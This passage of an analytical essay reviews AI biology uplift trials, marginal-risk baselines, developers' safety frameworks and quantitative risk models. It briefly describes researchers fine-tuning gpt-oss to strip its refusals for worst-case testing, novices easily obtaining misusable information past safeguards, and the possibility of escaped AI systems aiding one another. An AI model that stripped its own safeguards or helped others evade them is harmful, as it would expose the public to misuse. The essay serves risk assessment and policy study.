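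The gain across a whole plan can exceed the limit for one task, because gains at successive steps multiply. Five independent gains of 1.42 times would make success almost six times as likely. Hong and colleagues' estimate for completing the core tasks was only 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so there was no sign of such compounding. But only nine people completed those tasks, which is too few to say much about it.

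The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. The team had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that surveyed experts and successful forecasters also expected a larger effect than the trial found. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

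In a small trial, chance can easily produce a gap between groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine three-day task with bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in ChatGPT's favour about one time in four.

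Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that very few people can finish without AI, because a trial can't show uplift if most of the control group succeeds anyway. Active Site's trial shows that a task can also be too hard. If hardly anyone finishes with AI either, one or two people can decide the result. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. This would have helped in Active Site's trial, where people had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus.

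### Wrong advice from the models

The low completion rates seemed to support the view that tacit knowledge was the main barrier. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND offered another explanation for some of the failures in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, looking closely at DNA assembly, the only task at which the AI group had a lower success rate.

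Before starting that task in the laboratory, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right. The notebooks show that 27 people used the wrong materials in their final attempt, and four others used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

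The success rate at the manual stage was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). The higher figure may be too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway. Still, a large share of the failures began with a planning mistake, where a language model should have been most useful.

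They found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The newer models also cope better with badly written questions. As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 people had received good advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. AI would have raised the success rate at this task by 14 percentage points instead of slightly lowering it.

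The finding supports only part of Jia and colleagues' argument that people rely too much on inexperience as a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. (Nelly Mak worked on both pieces.) It also can't replace a new trial. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so the case that these models would be more helpful rests on the quality of their advice, not on what people have done with it.

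### Larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts without AI had scores on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

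The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. (These rounded rates give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment.) The study was also small, so a few unusual people could have had a large influence on the results. Ten people without a scientific background did the written problems, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with scientific training did the programming problems, usually one each.

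Even so, the difference from Active Site's result needs explaining. Better models can't be the main reason, because both groups of novices used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Manual work explains part of the difference, but Active Site's participants also struggled with a planning step that involved none. An expert who writes a test question usually includes the facts a model needs to answer it, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem, work out which facts matter and put them into a question. Performance on ready-made questions therefore probably overstates how much a model helps someone who doesn't know what to ask.

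In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often did better than novices using them, perhaps because the novices asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A trial measures a model and its users together, so uplift can grow as people learn to use AI, even if the model stays the same. The safety measures did little to stop these novices, nearly 90% of whom reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused.

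### Expert trials in system cards

AI developers run their own trials and report them in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. The biologists had doctorates but no experience of weapons or biodefence. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

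| Who wrote the plans | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six colleagues with only the internet. Differences between the models are less certain. The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5, but this could be chance, or it may be because the Opus 4.5 group had a fourth day over which to spread its 16 hours. The model alone did about as well as the biologists using it, so the biologists' general training seems to have added little to the written plan.

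No plan would have worked as written, because even the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had set its threshold for a notable result at an average below 1.8. A fall from 6.6 to 4.3 could still matter to a team that can find and fix the remaining mistakes. But even with a perfect plan, the team would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult for experts too.

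*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a newer exercise, which tested Claude Mythos 5.2, from Anthropic's November system card. Experts had 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios, about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have done the task in the time without AI. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

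Assuming an eight-hour working day, the graders' estimate implies that the model made experts more than seven times as fast. But the graders estimated rather than measured how long the work would have taken without the model, and such estimates can mislead. In Active Site's trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. A control group is the best way to find out which belief is more accurate.

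OpenAI's recent biology tests have used other methods. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked without human help, and an exercise in which two pandemic experts tried to get it to suggest new threats. The experts found it weak at combining known biology in creative ways. These tests show what the model can do but don't compare people with and without it.

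Developers have to reach conclusions before better trials are available. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A laboratory trial in which people with that training use the model would test this conclusion more directly than experts' written plans can.

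### Slow trials and fast models

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. In an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, trial co-author Luca Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model. Adding another model to a trial costs little once researchers have recruited the participants.

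This works best when a developer can reverse its decision. If a trial shows that a model on the developer's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards. But it can't undo the release of an open-weight model if the result arrives six months later, so the people deciding on such a release need to allow in advance for better tools and more skilful users.

Researchers can also compare two models directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot outside biology that randomly assigned each participant to use either the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight working hours to make AI training code run faster. Those with the newer model matched the older model group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

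Such a trial measures what the newer model adds to the older one, but not what either adds to the internet. In principle, researchers could combine its result with an earlier trial that compared the older model with the internet alone. If the older model doubled the internet-only success rate, and the newer model's rate is 1.5 times the older one's, then the newer model triples the internet-only rate. But this holds only if the tasks and participants in the two trials are comparable, and any error in the first trial carries over.

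### Paid volunteers and part of the chain

Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial. They could not study the tasks at home, write to an expert or post a question on a forum. A determined attacker would face none of these limits and, like Aum Shinrikyo, might continue for years. The trial's completion rates are therefore a poor guide to how often attackers would succeed.

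It is less clear whether the trial also understates uplift, because a determined person without AI would try harder too. If extra time raised success to 50% in both groups, AI would add no risk, even though the absolute risk would be higher. But if persistence mainly helped people who could ask a model about each new failure, the gap between the groups would widen. Researchers could test this by giving both groups more time and larger rewards for success. They could also let both groups ask other people for help, so that AI remained the only difference.

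A stand-in task also covers only part of what an attacker must do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and its participants carried out separate tasks instead of one continuous project. An attacker would also have to buy equipment, avoid attention and connect the steps. AI may help with some of this extra work, which would make the trial's estimate of uplift too low, but this work may also be the main bottleneck.

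### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about who should take part in these trials. Critics of novice trials argue that experts will benefit first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A model may be able to solve particular problems for trained people a year or more before it can guide a beginner through a whole project. Past attackers have often had training. Some of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons makers had scientific degrees, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

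The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass deaths. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, while its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have an expected 0.2. But the added risk from each group is that number multiplied by the increase in each person's chance of success. If AI raised a novice's chance from 0.001% to 0.002% and an expert's from 10% to 15%, the novices would add 0.003 expected successes and the experts 0.01. If it raised the novice's chance to 0.01% instead, the novices would add 0.027, nearly three times as much as the experts.

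There is little evidence on whether experts or novices gain more from AI assistance. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, a language model raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Several experts who examined Claude Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas the user knew least about, but one warned that this impression might be wrong because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

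Experts are also harder to test because few are available, and they differ so much in experience that two small groups may be unequal even after random assignment. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert serves as their own control by doing two similar tasks, one with AI and one without. Half start with AI and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. However, the tasks have to be equally hard, and experts who use AI first may learn something that helps them with the second task.

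Biology graduates with some laboratory experience would be good candidates for the next laboratory trial. They far outnumber virologists and need much less help than Active Site's novices, so a model that helps with one or two remaining difficulties might change their results the most.

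## Choosing the baseline: the world before AI or the models already released

In most uplift trials, the control group has the internet but no AI. Few real attackers still lack AI, because someone refused by one chatbot can try another, or download a model and remove its safeguards. Someone judging a new model in late 2026 can therefore compare it with a world without AI or with the models people already have. The same model may look dangerous in the first comparison and almost harmless in the second.

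### One model, four baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines, including the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. An analyst can also use a baseline with no AI at all, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does.

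Suppose the yearly chance of a particular attack is 2.5 in 1,000 once a new model is available. With invented figures for the baselines, its marginal risk might be:

| Baseline | Baseline risk (per 1,000) | Marginal risk (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| The AI models of 2023 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| The developer's previous model | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| The best rival model | 2.4 | 0.1 |

All four answers are correct, but the last best shows what the release itself changes, because without the release, attackers could use the rival model. A developer that compared the new model only with its own previous one would estimate the change at 0.5, which is five times too high.

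Williams and colleagues also list human performance as a baseline. Knowing whether a model can solve laboratory problems as well as a virologist is useful, but this comparison doesn't measure the risk that would exist without the model, which must be subtracted to find the risk the model adds.

A world without AI is also different from the world at a past date. If language models had never existed, people would have kept improving search engines and other software, just as people in Edgerton's world without computers would have improved their punched-card machines. A baseline fixed at 2023 leaves out those improvements. With either baseline, the analyst has to treat attackers and defenders alike. Taking AI away from hackers but keeping the patches it helped find would make the baseline risk too low and AI's contribution too high.

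### Twelve small steps

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces these options to one main choice, between a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. "Pre-AI" is a loose term because ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but the early biology trials found no significant uplift from 2023 models.

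A pre-AI baseline stays where it is, while a post-AI baseline moves with every release. Suppose each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before. If the risk starts at R₀, then after n releases it is

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

If each of 12 releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the final risk is 1.80 times what it was at the start, an increase of 80%. Under a rule that forbids any release that adds more than 10%, all 12 pass if developers measure each one against the last. If they measure against the starting point, the second release fails because the total increase is then 10.25%. Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome, in which every model seems safe enough alone while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares it to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

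Trials wouldn't reliably detect the increase either. If the 12 releases together had raised novices' success by 80%, a laboratory trial the size of Active Site's might have missed it, and would have had almost no chance of detecting the 5% increase from a single release.

Better defences can stop risk from building up across releases. If each release raises risk by 5% and defences then cut it by 5% before the next, risk falls by 0.25% per cycle (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975). But a developer that compares each model only with the last one can't tell whether risk is building up or falling.

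### Company policies and the EU code

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework, a policy on handling the most severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives Anthropic's July 2026 text and, for the other five, the versions covered in their brief.

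| Company | Date of text | How other models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Rivals' risks can help to justify going ahead, under special rules |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower security if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
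| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers uplift beyond available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It looks for uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

If two models could each enable the same attack, then on a literal reading of Meta's definition neither is critical, because the attack could still happen with the other. This odd result is the same problem of overdetermination that arose with the defender's three weapons.

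Before 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The 2025 version made an exception if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In February 2026, it substantially rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

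Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets conditions for arguing from marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because other developers' models pose risks anyway. Anthropic must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

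Comparison with competitors can also make Anthropic stricter. If all its competitors at the highest capability level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match their overall level of protection and to delay its own models until it can. If it has a clear lead at that level, it promises to delay its models until it has a strong safety argument of its own.

For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic uses a much older baseline. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace one of the few specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Anthropic can therefore use something close to a pre-AI baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and still use a post-AI baseline to help decide whether to go ahead anyway.

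OpenAI introduced its clause on rivals in April 2025, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company promises to confirm rigorously that the situation has changed, announce any adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting that framework by August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest cybersecurity level, and still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

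Google DeepMind had already softened its wording in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still said its security recommendations would be effective only if the whole field applied them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats security measures, which protect a model against theft, separately from safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues read the Code as allowing developers to compare their models with open-weight models when deciding on security. That makes sense, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether developers may use the same argument for safety measures.

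### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss, an open-weight model, with rivals' models before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues expected attackers to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so they did this themselves before testing it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and used OpenAI's best training methods. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, then trained it further in biology and hacking.

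Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the difference between gpt-oss and existing technology because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene after the release. In biology, they mainly compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on questions about laboratory protocols, and clearly ahead of all three models on a test of diagnosing failed experiments. In tests by SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that it posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models", and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

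They retrained only their own model, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with the others and overestimated the gap. That makes their conclusion about what this one release would change more convincing, but benchmark scores are weaker evidence about the risk itself.

The baseline also changed during the work. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. Once gpt-oss was available, the next developer could include it in the baseline. If five further open models each scored four points higher than the last, the fifth would score 20 points above gpt-oss, and every developer could have made the same case for release.

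Wallace and colleagues made a second comparison that could limit this drift. On all but one internal biology test, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High danger level. Comparing models to a danger level limits the drift only if the level stays fixed when rivals release new models. OpenAI defined High in biology as "meaningful counterfactual uplift" to novices, so the level is fixed only if the counterfactual is. If the counterfactual includes every rival model, a very capable model may provide no meaningful uplift and so never count as High.

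### The case for comparing with rivals

A safeguard may prevent little harm if competing models lack it. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 people a year who would misuse a model, and 950 of them switch to an equally capable model without a filter. The filter has stopped only 50, and it may also have blocked thousands of harmless requests from biologists and students.

Safeguards also cost money. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. If a company passes on such costs, some customers may move to a cheaper rival with weaker protection. A strict safeguard can then expose more people to less protected models. However, a reputation for safety may attract other customers.

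Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced models. This is a reason to compare the world in which a company goes ahead with the world in which it stops, as a counterfactual should. But the company has an obvious interest in the answer, and it has to predict how its rivals would respond.

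Fixed limits can also distort judgement. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, a company that can openly argue from marginal risk has less reason to understate what its model can do.

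### The case against

The argument works only if a developer judges its rivals correctly, which is hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still working out whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. A rival's published scores may be exaggerated or come from different tests, and outsiders can't see some of its safeguards. Competition also tempts developers to overrate a rival's capabilities and underrate its safeguards.

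Attackers may also fail to switch models because they don't know which one is both capable and unprotected, or because they lack the equipment to run it. If only 400 of the 1,000 people in the example switched, the filter would stop 600 rather than 50. Other attackers might use both models, one for planning and the other for writing code. Removing the filter would then help even people who already had the other model.

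Some harms add up across models. If two companies each have 10 million users, and each company's model seriously harms one user in a million through bad medical advice, there are 20 victims instead of 10. Williams and colleagues make the same point about losing control of AI systems. If each of two models carries an independent 1% chance of such an event, the chance that at least one causes it is almost 2%. Several escaped systems might also help one another, which would raise the total risk further.

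Comparing with rivals can also lower standards over time, because the least careful developer sets the level for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 90% of misuse and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they blocked only 55% and still keep its promise. If the rival's rate then dropped to 30%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards again.

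Gallagher gives several examples of companies bending their own rules. In one, xAI set a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not apply to coding models. This is good evidence that voluntary limits are weak under commercial pressure, but weaker evidence against comparing with rivals, because xAI did not justify its decision by pointing to another company's safeguards.

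A court might not accept the comparison either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could truthfully say that better precautions at their own mine would have changed nothing. Some legal systems would still hold all five owners liable.

Using already released models as the baseline is riskiest for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw. Suppose a developer releases an open model because attackers can already get the same help from a closed rival by bypassing its safeguards. If the rival's owner fixes that weakness a month later, the baseline risk falls, but the open model stays available. Comparing an open model with other open models, as Wallace and colleagues mainly did, avoids this problem because those models can't be withdrawn either.

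### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to the reasoning itself. He imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. It then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this discovery obviously doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable, and that people rarely accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for endangering lives. He adds that developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and that making marginal risk a normal standard works against such an agreement.

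The example is a strong moral argument, but a correct calculation of marginal risk would also give grounds to condemn the laboratory. One such laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year. With two, if their risks are independent, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is 21%, so each adds about ten percentage points to the risk from the other alone. The excuse is stronger when the harm would happen anyway.

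Krueger also argued that, with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total risk of human extinction is unacceptable, that share of it probably is too.

A reader replied with a hypothetical calculation in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first system built would determine the outcome, and it would have only a 10% chance of being safe enough.

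| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds less than three points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger accepted that his estimate had been too simple, because several developers could each be enough to cause the catastrophe, but answered that the estimate is more accurate when the risk is smaller. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system instead of 80%, the third would add 0.88 points to a total of 2.67%, almost exactly a third. He also noted that developers use similar technology, so their risks are not independent.

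For policy, the reader's example is a better argument against relying on marginal risk than for it. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the danger by only 2.88 points. Those reductions total less than nine points, but if all three developers stopped, the danger would fall by 89. The reader acknowledged that this calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination. Krueger suggested that with risks this large, coordination might be the whole problem, since even a self-interested developer would hardly want to take such a gamble.

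He also objected on practical grounds that a developer whose next model would add too much risk can add the same amount through several smaller releases. And if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. A limit on how fast the total may rise would deal with both problems better than a limit on each release, though somebody would have to divide the allowed increase among the companies.

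### The European transport rule

The GAMAB rule in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the last of 12 successive train systems that meet the rule is no more dangerous than the first. If a 5% increase in risk over the previous release were considered acceptable for AI, 12 releases that each added that much would raise the risk by 80%.

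The rule also compares a new system with good existing practice, but some AI policies let a developer compare itself with a less careful rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

The rule would be hard to apply to AI because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model is often added to those already in use. An open-weight model that is as dangerous as the last one meets the rule, but it may still add risk by reaching new users or by working well with other models. A strict version would also block a model that slightly helped attackers, even if it helped defenders or patients far more. Regulators could avoid this by applying the rule to the total risk that remains after defences, but they would then have to estimate that total.

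### Which baseline for which decision

A developer assessing what one release would change should use a post-AI baseline. That baseline should include the models that likely attackers can get and use at the time, with their safeguards as they work in practice. For an open-weight release, the developer should also consider how the baseline may change over the years people will keep using the model.

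A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the risk of an attack needs a pre-AI baseline. To decide how much risk society should accept, it needs to know the absolute risk and weigh it against the benefits, which none of these baselines measure.

In the example of the four baselines, suppose a government is willing to accept a yearly risk of 2 in 1,000. The best rival model has already brought the risk to 2.4 in 1,000, and the new release would raise it to 2.5. The developer would be right that its model adds only 0.1, but the total would still exceed the government's limit. Blocking the release would not solve this, because the risk would stay at 2.4. To get back to 2, the government would also have to act on the models already in use or strengthen defences. If the rival model is open-weight, the government would have to rely mainly on defences.

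Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Reporting the added risk against both baselines for every major release would help developers do this. Readers could then see small increases over earlier models adding up to a growing increase over the pre-AI world, which they could miss if they saw either figure in a single report.

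## From measured uplift to an estimate of risk

Reporting added risk against either baseline requires an estimate of how likely the harm is, but an uplift trial measures only how many people complete a task. Suppose a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory work. The risk of a biological attack would rise fivefold only if every possible attack depended on novices doing that work and nothing else changed. Some attackers already have the skill and would gain little from AI. But more people might attempt an attack if success became more likely, which would raise the risk further.

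### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by researchers at SaferAI, describes a way to get from a model's abilities to an estimate of yearly harm. For deliberate misuse, the calculation has four factors:

expected yearly harm = N × A × P × D

Expected annual harm is N × A × P × D, where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the damage from each success. Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected harm is $2 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 5%, the expected harm rises to $10 million. If the number of groups also doubles because success is more likely, it reaches $20 million.

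The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations, so they keep a representative few, chosen for plausibility and past attacks.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario. They divide the chance of success into steps that an expert can judge. Too much detail can make the estimate worse, because a list of specific steps may omit routes that an overall judgement would have covered.
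3. Estimate the baseline risk without AI. As a check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.
4. Choose indicators, meaning measurements of AI systems that bear on each factor. SaferAI mostly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts what the indicators imply. For example, if a certain coding task is the hardest that a model can reliably do, how likely is a criminal group with that model to develop a particular kind of malware? The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range.
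6. Simulate. A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the yearly damage is to exceed any given amount.

A numerical estimate of risk is much easier to test than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the yearly figures barely change, its assumptions need rechecking.

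### More capable graduates

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied similar reasoning to a scenario in which one to five people engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He imagined that AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers to plan. He estimated that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

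In this scenario, the share of graduates with the skill rises elevenfold, from about 1% to 11%, but the risk rises only about sevenfold. One reason is that people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for roughly half of the expected attempts by people with the skill in the baseline, and AI only doubles the share of doctorate holders who have the skill, from 20% to 40%. Righetti also assumed that capable graduates would become twice as likely to try. The risk would have risen less without that assumption.

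His 90% ranges are very wide. The yearly chance could be 0.15% to 13% with AI and 0.02% to 1.4% without it, so the top of the range without AI is above his central estimate with AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

### A fivefold uplift and a doubled risk

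The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked people how a trial result would change their view of the risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the Active Site results were known, the respondents predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

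| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and one trial is weak evidence for ranking the groups.

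The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

They then considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did so while the internet-only group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. A fivefold uplift in the trial therefore roughly doubled their estimate of the risk.

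A simple formula shows how such a gap can arise. It is only an illustration, not the forecasters' own model:

new risk ÷ old risk = (1 − f) + f × u

Here f is the share of the old risk that passes through the uplifted step, and u is the uplift at that step. If a quarter of the risk passes through it and the uplift is fivefold, the new risk is 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 times the old risk. The other three quarters might come from laboratory accidents, governments and trained virologists, none of which depend on a novice learning to do laboratory work.

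With a share of one third, the formula comes closer to the forecasters' medians, raising 0.3% to 0.7% for a fivefold uplift and to 1.2% for a tenfold one. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, though. A model that helped novices that much in the laboratory would probably also be better at planning an attack, and some forecasters may have allowed for this.

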